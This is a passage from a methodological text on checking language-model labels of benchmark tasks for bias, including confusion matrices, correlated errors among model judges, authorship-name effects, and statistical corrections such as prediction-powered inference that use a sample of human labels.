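| A | As many up as down between every two neighbouring levels | 68% | 0.85 | 0 | 40 |
| B | All up | 68% | 0.85 | +0.32 levels | 64 |
| C | Towards the middle of the scale | 68% | 0.81 | 0 | 20 |

Alpha squares each difference, so a label one level too high counts the same as a label one level too low. A researcher who published only agreement and alpha couldn't tell A from B, although B puts 60% more tasks at level 4 than the person does. Coding more tasks wouldn't help either, because B's and C's errors don't cancel in a count over thousands of tasks the way A's largely do.

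### Label frequencies and the confusion matrix

The quickest check is to count how often each coder uses each label on the same tasks. This would catch both B and C, and reveal any labels that a coder never uses.

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) altered the internal activity of Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, to stop it repeating a planted falsehood. Annotators then judged 50 of its answers as corrected, partly corrected, unchanged, degraded or already correct. One first-round annotator was a language model, which used only three of the five labels and never chose "degraded" or "already correct". Of the two people who did the final coding, one used four labels and the other used all five.

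In the final human labels, three answers got worse after the intervention, but anyone relying on the model's labels alone would have concluded that it did no harm. Yet the model agreed well with a person on the simpler question of whether an answer had been corrected, with a kappa of 0.76, compared with 0.68 between the two people. The model may have left the "already correct" label unused because it was called "no regression" in the first round, a name that annotators sometimes misread.

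Similar frequencies don't prove that the labels are right, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. The table of one coder's labels against the other's, called a confusion matrix, shows where the errors are. This is the matrix for model C:

| Person's level | Model: 1 | Model: 2 | Model: 3 | Model: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 48 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 48 | 0 |
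| 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The diagonal counts the tasks that the model and the person rated the same. Numbers to the right of it count tasks that the model rated higher than the person did, and numbers to the left count tasks it rated lower. Model C rated half of the person's level 1 tasks higher and half of the level 4 tasks lower, so it underuses the ends of the scale.

The matrix also works for unordered categories. Suppose a model and a person disagree about whether 22 tasks belong to an accountant or a bookkeeping clerk. If the model chose "clerk" for 20 of them, it is probably biased towards that label, but if it chose "clerk" for 11, the line between the two occupations is probably unclear.

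A model with a systematic bias can miss every case of a rare but important category. In *SkillSelect-Serve*, a model rated the risk of skills (packages of instructions for AI agents) on a four-level scale. Its ratings matched those of two human annotators on 70.8% of 120 skills, with a kappa of 0.57. But it gave a medium rating to all six skills that the annotators rated high-risk. Six cases are few, but a safety filter is supposed to stop skills like these.

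### Signed differences, overall and by group

On an ordered scale, the researcher can summarise the direction of error in one number:

mean signed difference = sum of (model's level − person's level) / number of tasks

A positive mean signed difference means that the model rates tasks higher than the person does. In the relevance ratings from *SkillSelect-Serve* described earlier, irrelevant counts as 0, helpful as 1 and core as 2. The two annotators' combined ratings differed from those of the main model, Claude Sonnet, on 108 of 300 pairs, and were higher on 100 of those. If the direction had been random, they would have been higher on about 54. Nearly all the differences were a single level, so the mean signed difference was about −0.3 on a scale that runs only from 0 to 2.

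This strictness doesn't show up in the usual agreement figures. Kappa was 0.46, which indicates a problem but not its direction, and 99% of the model's ratings were within one level of the people's, which suggests no problem. The paper argues that strict labels make its results conservative, because its recommendation system gets credit for fewer suitable skills. That is reasonable for the system's own success rate, but comparisons with rival systems are reliable only if the strictness lowered every system's score about equally.

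An overall mean can also hide bias. Model C's mean signed difference is zero, but when tasks are grouped by the level the person gave them, it is +0.5 at level 1, +0.2 at level 2, −0.2 at level 3 and −0.5 at level 4. Some of this pattern would appear even with an unbiased model, because the tasks a person puts at level 4 include a few they have overrated, which any other coder will tend to rate lower. To see how much of the pattern this explains, the researcher can calculate the same differences for a second person's labels, grouped by the first person's levels.

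The next step is to repeat the calculation for each benchmark and subject area. Suppose the 200 tasks come equally from a mathematics benchmark and a customer-service benchmark, and all of model A's upward errors are in mathematics. Its mean signed difference would be +0.32 for mathematics and −0.32 for customer service. These cancel out across all 200 tasks, so model A looked unbiased in the first table, but its labels would exaggerate the difference between the two benchmarks by 0.64 levels.

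Small groups of tasks can look biased by chance. The 95% interval around +0.32 extends about 0.09 in each direction with 100 tasks per benchmark, and about 0.20 with 20 tasks.

### Re-reading the disagreements

The counts show which way the labels lean, but someone has to read the tasks to find out why. The readers should see both labels in random order, without knowing which came from the model. For each task, they record one of four verdicts:

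- One label breaks a rule in the codebook.
- Both labels fit the codebook.
- The codebook has no rule for the case.
- A coder lacked a file or other information.

The researcher then reveals who gave each label. If most of the rule-breaking labels are the model's and they lean the same way, the model is biased. If most of them are the person's, the reference labels need correcting. If the codebook has no rule for most of the cases, the researcher needs to revise it before blaming either coder.

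Reading the disagreements can also reveal a shortcut that a table would not show. Before using a model to rate risk, *SkillSelect-Serve* tried a keyword rule, which matched a stronger model's ratings on only 34.2% of 120 skills. The rule rated too many skills high-risk because harmless words such as "token" matched its security patterns. A reader would probably notice the repeated word after a few dozen disagreements. A model may also respond to a surface feature, for example by raising the level whenever a task mentions a spreadsheet.

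### Separating ambiguity from the model's own errors

Some tasks would divide careful people too, so not every departure from the reference labels is the model's fault. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way to estimate how much of the error comes from ambiguity in the task. Their method is for ordered scales and has three steps:

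1. Sort the model's errors by size. An error of one level is a "boundary" error, and an error of two or more levels is a "conceptual" one.
2. Give the model's instructions to new human coders who had no part in making the reference labels, and sort their errors in the same way.
3. For each size of error, divide the model's error rate, m, using the new coders' error rate, h:

   part due to the task = m × h / (h + m)

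   part due to the model = m − part due to the task

The idea is that an error people also make often is more likely to come from the task. Here is an example with invented rates:

| Size of error | New human coders | Model | Due to the task | Due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 20% | 30% | 12% | 18% |
| Two or more levels | 2% | 10% | 1.7% | 8.3% |

Xu and colleagues tested the method on four education datasets, including one that rates how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. Two graduate students coded 40 items from each dataset. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, and nearly all of the improvement was in error due to the model. Error due to the task changed by less than one percentage point. The researchers take this as evidence that the method separates the two sources of error.

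That evidence is weaker than it looks because the formula itself keeps the part due to the task fairly stable. If people make an error 10% of the time and the model's rate falls from 40% to 30%, the part due to the task falls only from 8% to 7.5%, whatever caused the improvement.

The formula also does not account for which tasks the errors are on. If people and the model each make a boundary error on 20% of tasks, it attributes half of the model's errors to the task, whether they made them on the same tasks or different ones. Because it uses only the size of each error, a model that always errs upwards gets the same result as one that errs in both directions.

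A researcher who has collected the new human labels can avoid these problems by comparing each one with the model's label for the same task. Suppose the reference label is 2. If a new coder and the model both gave 3, the error is more likely to be in the reference label or the codebook. If the new coder gave 2 and only the model gave 3, the error is more likely to be the model's.

Splitting errors by size still helps in deciding what to try next. Xu and colleagues suggest adding examples near the boundary when most errors are off by one level, and rewriting the definition when many are off by more. For the ratings of teachers' replies, where people's errors were mostly off by one level, improving the prompt with 200 more labelled examples helped the model considerably. For a dataset of tutors' teaching moves, where people's errors were mostly larger, no prompting method helped much. This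 guidance is plausible but not established, since it rests on four datasets and two coders.

### Labels that follow a name

A coder's labels may also depend on what it is told about where a text comes from. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, measured this effect with 30 pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair told the same story in the same style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. One was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, and the other was by GPT-4. Thirteen models and 556 people judged which text matched the style better. Some saw no authors' names, some saw the correct names, and some saw the names swapped.

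| Names shown | Models chose GPT-4's text | People chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correct | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 64.1% | 61.5% |

The texts were the same throughout, so the swap alone moved the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and the people's by 13.7. The models' bias was about as large with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and it remained at temperature zero. Repeated runs wouldn't have revealed the bias, because the models chose fairly consistently from one run to the next.

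Literary style is an extreme case. Without names, the models were split almost evenly between the two texts, so even a weak cue could change the result. A task's arithmetic leaves less room for interpretation, so names probably affect ratings of demand levels less. But benchmark names and difficulty tiers have reputations too. A model that reads "olympiad, hard" above a problem may rate it as more demanding than the same problem under "school test, easy". If it does, a finding that olympiad tasks demand more reasoning would partly reflect the label above the problems.

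This is another reason to withhold the benchmark's name from the coder. The researcher should also withhold the difficulty tier, and remove both from file names and task numbers. A model may still recognise a well-known benchmark from its training data or from the format of the questions.

A researcher can measure the effect by repeating the swap. The model codes 100 tasks without a benchmark name, then with the true name and tier, and then with the name and tier of an easier or harder benchmark. This doesn't require human labels, because any consistent difference between the versions must come from the name.

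### Completion times and an outside record

Completion time is one of the few properties researchers can check against an outside standard. In *BRIDGE*, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimate how many minutes an expert would need for tasks in Cybench, a set of challenges from cybersecurity competitions. They compared the estimates with the time until someone first solved each challenge. Those times ranged from under 5 minutes to over 24 hours.

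Both models put the challenges in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. Liu and colleagues measured the size of the errors by the share of estimates that were between half and twice the recorded time. Their own method, which infers a task's length from how often AI systems succeed at it, was within that range for 92.3% of the challenges, markedly more than either model.

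Three features of the comparison affect how much of this error belongs to the models:

- The record is the time of the fastest solver, but the prompt asked about an experienced person working alone. If dozens of teams attempt a challenge, the first to finish will be much quicker than a typical expert, so even a perfect estimate for the expert would look too high.
- The prompt warned that such challenges often contain time-consuming dead ends, which may have pushed the estimates up.
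- The prompt included the competition's name and the challenge's difficulty label, and told the models to use the label for calibration. The correct ordering may therefore come partly from the label instead of the models' reading of the task.

The models made a different error on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that human annotators had sorted into four time ranges, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. Compared with the annotators' ranges, the models' estimates were too close together and barely separated the longer problems from each other, even though the prompt listed nearly the same four ranges as reference points. The prompt also included an instruction to lean towards higher estimates when unsure. A researcher should remove such an instruction before concluding that a model overestimates.

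Overestimation and compression need different summaries. As with the ratio version of alpha, the comparison should use ratios, here each estimate divided by the recorded time. These figures are invented:

| Recorded time | Model that triples every time | Model that compresses the range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| 10 hours | 30 hours | 4 hours |
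| Median ratio | 3 | 1 |

Dividing the first model's estimates by three would correct them completely. The second model has a perfect median ratio, but its estimates shrink a sixtyfold difference between the shortest and longest tasks to eightfold. Researchers should therefore report the ratio separately for short, medium and long tasks, along with the share of estimates within a factor of two.

### When several models make the same mistake

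Researchers often have several models code each task and take the majority label, hoping that the models will correct each other. Suppose three coders each get 85% of yes-or-no labels right and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.94

If the three coders make their errors on the same tasks, the majority vote is right 85% of the time, the same as a single coder.

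Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. In one collection of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of this agreement, since two models that gave the same right answer would both be marked wrong.

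The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even from different companies. Kim and colleagues point out that newer models that look different may therefore be converging. This makes it harder to find an independent coder, which is a particular concern when the coder is also one of the systems being evaluated, as in the ADeLe battery.

Later studies measured how shared errors affect a vote. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This resembles coding a task property because each model read a text and chose among fixed labels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in pairs drawn from two datasets. For their study, the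 fourth column below is calculated from the models' average accuracy.

| Study | Models | Average accuracy | Majority, if errors were unrelated | Actual majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 68% | About 94% | 72% |
| Hossain and colleagues, RewardBench | 3 | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Hossain and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | 3 | 71% | 80% | 68% |

Voting added little in the first two cases and slightly hurt accuracy in the third. In Kohli's study, the best single model was right 71.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as all nine together. People disagreed strongly on a third of the sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" were defensible readings. But differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall.

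Both studies convert the overlap into an equivalent number of independent coders:

independent coders = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. To calculate r, the researcher marks each model's label on each human-coded task as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlates every pair of models. Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39 and were equivalent to 2.2 independent coders. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6. The three models in the other study had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4. Hossain and colleagues caution that the equivalent number of coders measures the information in the votes and doesn't predict the majority's accuracy.

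A more varied panel has more independent errors, but it may not code better, because less accurate coders can outvote accurate ones. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller open ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent coders on RewardBench, compared with 1.9 for the six alone. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the six leading models scored 90.0% and a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3%.

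Shared errors can also lean in one direction. All nine of Kohli's models mislabeled the same 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs. In just over half of their mistakes on these pairs, they answered "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5% of all pairs. A majority vote keeps such a bias, so the researcher should repeat the frequency and direction checks on the combined labels. On an ordered scale, the correlation between models' errors can miss the bias if it is calculated from signed differences instead of from whether each label is right or wrong. For example, if three models each rate every task one level too high, apart from unrelated random errors, the correlation will be about zero.

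Models can agree with each other because they share an interpretation that people would reject. In *SkillSelect-Serve*, a second model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, rated relevance. Its kappa with Claude Sonnet was 0.62, while the two models' kappas with people were 0.51 and 0.46. The 0.62 covers a larger set of pairs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

If people checked only the tasks on which the models disagree, they would miss the errors the models share, as happens in adjudication. Kohli's models were unanimous on 319 sentence pairs and wrong on 29 of them, so a random sample of 50 unanimous labels would contain four or five errors on average.

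## Carrying coding error into the evaluation's conclusions

Suppose a model mislabels 15% of tasks, and a researcher uses its labels to study whether AI systems fail more often on tasks that require planning. The errors could hide part of a real difference in success rates or create a difference that doesn't exist. Which happens depends mostly on whether the errors are related to the systems' success.

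### Random errors shrink a real gap

Suppose AI systems solve 80% of tasks that don't require planning and 40% of tasks that do, a gap of 40 percentage points. Suppose also that a language model labels 85% of the tasks in each group correctly, so its sensitivity and specificity for planning are both 85%, and that its errors are unrelated to whether the systems solve the task.

| | Half of tasks require planning | A tenth of tasks require planning |
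|---|---|---|
| "Planning" labels that are right | 85% | 39% |
| Success on tasks labelled "planning" | 46.0% | 64.5% |
| Success on tasks labelled "no planning" | 74.0% | 79.2% |
| Observed gap | 28.0 points | 14.7 points |

The observed gap is too small because each labelled group contains tasks that belong in the other. Statisticians call this attenuation. It is worse for the rare property because most of the tasks labelled "planning" don't require it. The size of the effect follows from how often each label is right:

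observed gap = true gap × (share of "planning" labels that are right + share of "no planning" labels that are right − 1)

For the rare property, the factor in brackets is 0.39 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.37. If the errors are unrelated to success, a researcher can estimate this factor from human labels and divide the observed gap by it.

Attenuation can also distort comparisons between properties. If a common property and a rare one both lower success by 40 points, and a model codes them equally well, the common one will appear to lower success by about twice as much.

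Random errors in coding one property can create a false effect for another. Suppose planning lowers the success rate by 40 percentage points and length has no effect of its own. Half of the tasks are long, and 80% of long tasks require planning, compared with 20% of short ones. With perfect labels, a regression on both properties would estimate a drop of 40 points for planning and 0 for length. If the language model codes planning with 85% sensitivity and specificity, the estimates become about 22 points for planning and 15 for length. The regression attributes some of planning's effect to length because length helps to identify the planning tasks that the model missed. A comparison of many related properties therefore tends to be biased towards those that are easiest to code.

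### Errors related to success can create a gap

Differential error, whose rate depends on the outcome, can make a task property appear related to success when it isn't. Suppose half of 1,000 tasks require planning, and systems solve 60% of tasks whether or not they require planning. The coding model correctly labels 85% of the planning tasks. It also wrongly labels as "planning" 25% of the other tasks that systems failed, but only 5% of those they solved.

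| | Solved | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "planning", and requires it | 255 | 170 | |
| Labelled "planning", but doesn't require it | 15 | 50 | |
| **All labelled "planning"** | **270** | **220** | **55.1%** |
| Labelled "no planning", but requires it | 45 | 30 | |
| Labelled "no planning", and doesn't require it | 285 | 150 | |
| **All labelled "no planning"** | **330** | **180** | **64.7%** |

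The labels are right for 86% of tasks, with a kappa of 0.72, but they produce a false gap of almost 10 points. With 1,000 tasks, that gap would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.002). Camuffo and colleagues warn that even labels with 95% accuracy can bias an estimate if the errors are related to the variables under study. In this example, if the model's only errors were to label 50 of the failed tasks "planning" when they didn't require it, its accuracy would be 95% and the false gap would be 12 points.

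A model can make such errors without seeing any results. Suppose 26% of the tasks that don't require planning are confusingly written, and systems fail 77% of those tasks and 27% of the clearly written ones. The coder overlooks the short solution to half of the confusing tasks and labels them "planning", but labels all the clear ones correctly. Its false-positive rate is then about 25% on failed tasks and 5% on solved ones. The rates differ because confusing wording causes errors by both the coder and the systems being tested, so the label in effect records the coder's own difficulty with the task.

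Shared blind spots can also hide a real gap, if the coder's missed labels are concentrated among failed tasks.

To look for differential error, the researcher calculates the model's error rates separately for solved and failed human-coded tasks. In the example, 300 human-coded tasks would include about 60 failed tasks without the property, 15 of them falsely labelled, and 90 solved tasks without it, 4 or 5 of them falsely labelled. That difference is too large to plausibly be chance. With 100 human-coded tasks, the counts would be about 5 of 20 and 1 or 2 of 30, which could easily be chance. The check is worth repeating for each AI system, because a coder may share more blind spots with some systems than with others.

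*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared random and differential errors in a simulation. Three coders read 10,000 patient records and recorded whether each patient had a bad reaction. A regression then estimated how much a new drug raised the risk. The true effect was 1.0 in log odds.

| Coder's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
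| Misses 25% of reactions among patients who took the drug, and 1% among the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions among patients who took the drug, and 30% among the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate coder gave the estimate closest to the truth. The other two were almost equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous. A researcher who chose between those two by accuracy would not know that their errors skewed the estimate in opposite directions.

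### When model labels can enter a regression

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, work out when researchers can put a model's labels into a regression as they are. The labels are safe in every analysis only if they exactly match the measurement they replace on every text. Small errors aren't safe enough, because they may still be related to the variables in the regression.

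For one particular regression, the condition is less strict. When the label is the predictor, as in the planning example, their result amounts to:

observed gap = true gap × attenuation factor + gap caused by related errors

With random errors and a rare property, the observed gap was 40 × 0.37 + 0, or about 15 points. With differential error and no true gap, it was 0 + 10, or 10 points. In a real study both terms may be present, so the observed gap can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

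Labels can also be the outcome, for example when a researcher asks whether newer benchmarks contain more planning tasks than older ones. The bias in the estimated difference is then the model's average error in the new group minus its average error in the old group. If the model overstates the share of planning tasks by 8 points in new benchmarks and 2 points in old ones, the estimated difference will be 6 points too high. If it overstates both shares by 8 points, the estimated difference will be correct.

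For prediction, such as asking a model which tasks AI systems will fail, Ludwig and colleagues instead require that the model not have learned the answers in training, for example from published results on popular benchmarks. They found that telling a model to ignore what it knows from after a certain date doesn't reliably solve this problem. The same problem could affect coding, since a model that has learned that AI systems fail a benchmark may rate that benchmark's tasks as more demanding.

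Without human labels, a researcher can't tell whether these conditions hold. Ludwig and colleagues had several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, label the topics of 10,000 bills from the US Congress. They then estimated how the topics related to facts about each bill's sponsor, such as party. Changing the model or the prompt changed the estimates substantially. Ludwig and colleagues reject treating different prompts or models as independent measurements to solve this, because the errors are correlated. They recommend having people label a small random sample instead.

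### Correcting a share with human labels

Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 tasks "planning". People code a random 500 of those tasks without seeing the model's labels, and they disagree with the model on 60 of them (12%). The model labelled 45 tasks "planning" that the people didn't, and missed 15 that they did. It therefore applied the label to 30 more tasks than the people did, or 6% of the sample. Subtracting 6 percentage points from the model's 30% gives a corrected estimate of 24% for the full set.

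The standard error comes from two sources of chance variation:

standard error = √(variance of the model's labels / 10,000 + variance of the differences / 500)

The variance of the model's labels is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The variance of the differences is 0.12 − 0.06² = 0.1164. The standard error is therefore about 1.6 points, compared with √(0.24 × 0.76 / 500), or 1.9 points, for the human labels alone. People would have to code about 720 tasks to reach 1.6 points without the model. (The formula treats the 500 tasks as separate from the 10,000, which makes it slightly cautious here.)

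The corrected estimate is more precise than one from the human labels alone because it depends less on which tasks people happen to code. If the 500 tasks included unusually many that require planning, the model's rate among them might be 33% and the human rate 27%. The human labels alone would then give 27%, but the difference between the two rates would still be 6 points, so the corrected estimate would still be 24%.

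This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, a method from the 2023 paper *Prediction-Powered Inference* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. The method also works for medians and regression coefficients, and it makes no assumptions about how the model produces its labels. The confidence intervals are valid even if the labels are inaccurate, though more accurate labels make them narrower.

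However, inaccurate model labels can make the basic correction less precise than human labels alone. If people disagreed with the model on 25% of the tasks instead of 12%, with the same 6-point difference, the standard error would be 2.3 points. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) addresses this with a tuning parameter, chosen from the data, that weights the model's labels. A weight of 0 uses only human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the basic correction. With 12% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.63 and lowers the standard error to 1.4 points. With 25% disagreement, the best weight gives a standard error of 1.8 points, slightly better than human labels alone.

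Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, corrects the label of each task before the analysis:

corrected label = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / probability that people code the task

The second part applies only to tasks that people coded. The predicted label can be the language model's own label, or it can come from a statistical model that predicts the human label from the language model's label and other facts about the task. The researcher trains the statistical model on some of the human-coded tasks and applies it to others, so that no task influences its own prediction.

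In the example, people code each task with a probability of 0.05, so every difference counts 20 times:

| Tasks | Number | Corrected label for each |
|---|---|---|
| Not coded by people, or coded with no disagreement | 9,940 | The model's label, 1 or 0 |
| Model chose "planning", people didn't | 45 | 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05 = −19 |
| People chose "planning", model didn't | 15 | 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.05 = 20 |

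The corrected labels add up to 2,400, or 24% of the 10,000 tasks, although a label of −19 means nothing for a single task. The researcher can use the labels as the outcome in a regression, but not to pick out individual planning tasks.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one, a model labeled 500 texts for misinformation with 78% accuracy. The share of misinformation estimated directly from its labels was off by 9 percentage points on average, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With 100 human labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its interval contained the true share 96% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. On datasets where the model's accuracy was about 60% or lower, the correction added little precision.

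Both methods require every task to have a known, non-zero chance of being selected for human coding. The chances can differ, so the researcher may oversample tasks that probably have a rare property. But 500 tasks taken only from the benchmark that was easiest to code can't be used to correct the labels for other benchmarks.

As when testing a configuration, the researcher shouldn't estimate the correction on tasks they used to tune the prompt, because it would then be too small. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using the human sample both to pick the model and prompt with the least bias and to correct that bias, but separate samples are safer when there are many configurations.

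### Correcting a gap in success rates

Egami and colleagues' method covers labels used as outcomes, but evaluation researchers usually want to know how a task property predicts success. According to the lecture notes *LLMs for Social Science*, the method can also handle labels used as predictors. Ludwig and colleagues give a correction for this case in linear regression. With one yes-or-no property, such as whether a task involves planning, their correction amounts to correcting the number of planning tasks separately among solved and failed tasks.

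The following example applies this to the earlier case of differential error, scaled up to 10,000 tasks. People code a random sample of 500, so each sampled task represents 20 tasks.

| | Solved tasks | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Labelled "planning" by the model | 2,700 | 2,200 |
| Labelled "planning" by the model, among the 500 | 135 | 110 |
| Labelled "planning" by people, among the 500 | 150 | 100 |
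| Correction | +15 × 20 = +300 | −10 × 20 = −200 |
| Corrected number of planning tasks | 3,000 | 2,000 |

Systems solved 60% of the tasks that require planning (3,000 of 5,000) and 60% of the others, so the false 10-point gap has disappeared.

A real sample wouldn't match the true rates so exactly. The corrected gap has a standard error of about 3.6 points, compared with 4.4 for an estimate from the human labels alone. The corrected gap's 95% interval would extend about 7 points on either side. The uncorrected gap of 10 points would look more certain despite being wrong, because its interval would extend only about 2 points on either side.

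The wider interval makes small effects hard to detect. With error rates like these, 500 human labels would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 10 points. Detecting a 5-point gap as reliably would take more than 2,000 labels.

Ludwig and colleagues tested their correction on the bills from Congress, which trained people had already labelled. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for a few of them, and checked how often a 95% confidence interval contained the answer from the human labels. They did this for many combinations of topic, sponsor characteristic and prompt. These are the results for labels from GPT-5-mini, used as the outcome:

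| Labels used | Typical combination | Combination near the bottom (5th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 91% | 59% |
| Corrected with 125 human labels | 90% | 84% |
| Corrected with 250 human labels | 93% | 90% |

The uncorrected labels did well in a typical analysis, but a researcher cannot tell from those labels alone whether an analysis is typical or one where the interval misses the answer 40% of the time. With 250 human labels, the corrected estimates were also more precise than estimates from the human labels alone, though this advantage mostly disappeared when people had labelled a quarter of the bills.

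### When the human labels are wrong too

These corrections replace the model's errors with the human coders' errors. If people also tend to label confusing tasks "planning", and systems fail those tasks, the false gap will remain after the correction.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds another stage. Two people code a random sample of items, and an expert decides the final label for a random subset of that sample. The researcher uses the expert's labels to correct the two coders' labels, then uses those corrected labels to correct the model's.

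The expert can spend more time on items where the two people disagreed but should also review some on which they agreed, as in any adjudication. In Chew and Williams's simulations, some items were hard for both people and models, so their mistakes overlapped. When the ordinary human labels contained useful information, typical errors were 10 to 17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone, and confidence intervals remained accurate. The method still assumes that the expert's label is correct, or at least that it defines what the study is meant to measure.

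Some tasks have more than one defensible label, so even an expert can't determine a single correct one. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* therefore objects to correction methods that assume one right answer for every text. It proposes reporting a range of results, using disagreement between models to estimate how many texts are ambiguous. In a simple version of this idea, if several models agree that 20% of tasks are "planning" and disagree about whether another 8% are, the share of planning tasks would lie between 20% and 28%.

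Such a range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure when the codebook is ambiguous. But it is too narrow if the models assign the same wrong label, as Kohli's nine models sometimes did.

### How often model labels change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often coding errors lead to wrong conclusions in practice. The term "hacking" alludes to "p-hacking", where researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. They use it for any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model or prompt, whether or not anyone intended it.

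Researchers took 37 coding tasks from 21 social science datasets, such as identifying the political position of sentences in party manifestos. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in one group of texts than in another". They ran each test with human labels and with model labels, and counted an error when the conclusions differed at the usual 5% significance level.

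| Labels | False effect, when human labels showed none | Missed effect, when human labels showed one | Significant effect in the wrong direction | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without an effect in the human labels. Random labels missed nearly every effect but rarely produced a false one. The models found many more real effects but also produced about three times as many false ones as random labels did, as one would expect if their errors were related to the groups being compared. Even when GPT-4o correctly found an effect, its estimate of the effect's size was off by 41% on average.

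Accurate labels reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not eliminate it. In one coding task, some labels with an F1 of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Errors were most common when a result was close to the significance threshold, and Baumann and colleagues found no significant relationship between the risk of error and how well human coders agreed. They report that prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. However, their analysis explained only 15% of the total variation and accounted for accuracy separately, so a prompt that improves accuracy could still help.

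A researcher who chose the model and prompt by their results could reach almost any conclusion. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Baumann and colleagues recommend committing to the combinations in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

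They also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left false effects at 30% or more. The statistical corrections brought false effects down to near the intended 5%, but missed up to 60 percentage points more real effects than the uncorrected labels. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the lowest overall risk on average, about 20%.

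That seems to contradict Ludwig and colleagues, who found that corrected model labels beat human labels alone. The results probably differ because the quality of the labels differed. Baumann and colleagues included many coding tasks on which models did badly, and poor labels add little information to a human sample. Baumann and colleagues also counted significant results, whereas Ludwig and colleagues measured the size of the error in an estimate. It is sensible to calculate the standard error with and without the model's labels, and to use them only if they reduce it.

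The 31% is a poor forecast for a careful study today. The best model tested was GPT-4o, and the models could write at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, which left no room to reason first. The study also treats the human result as the truth, so a hypothesis with a p-value of 0.06 counts as having no effect. A second team of human coders would probably have reached some different conclusions too, as happened when Baranski and colleagues had messages recoded. Baumann and colleagues found their estimates largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results, but they didn't measure how often a second human coding would change the conclusion.

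Later tests with newer models suggest that the problem persists. Yang and Wang reanalysed a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, in which people had scored the pupils' essays. The original estimate of the programme's effect was 0.44. When eight models scored the same essays, all of them gave a positive and significant effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, at least a fifth smaller than the original. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores (0.73) gave a fairly low estimate, while the highest estimate came from a model with a correlation of 0.65.

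In a second reanalysis, even the direction of the result depended on which model was used. The original study found that Russian state television was more likely to credit the country's officials with good economic news than to blame them for bad news. Some models reproduced this result, and others gave the opposite one.

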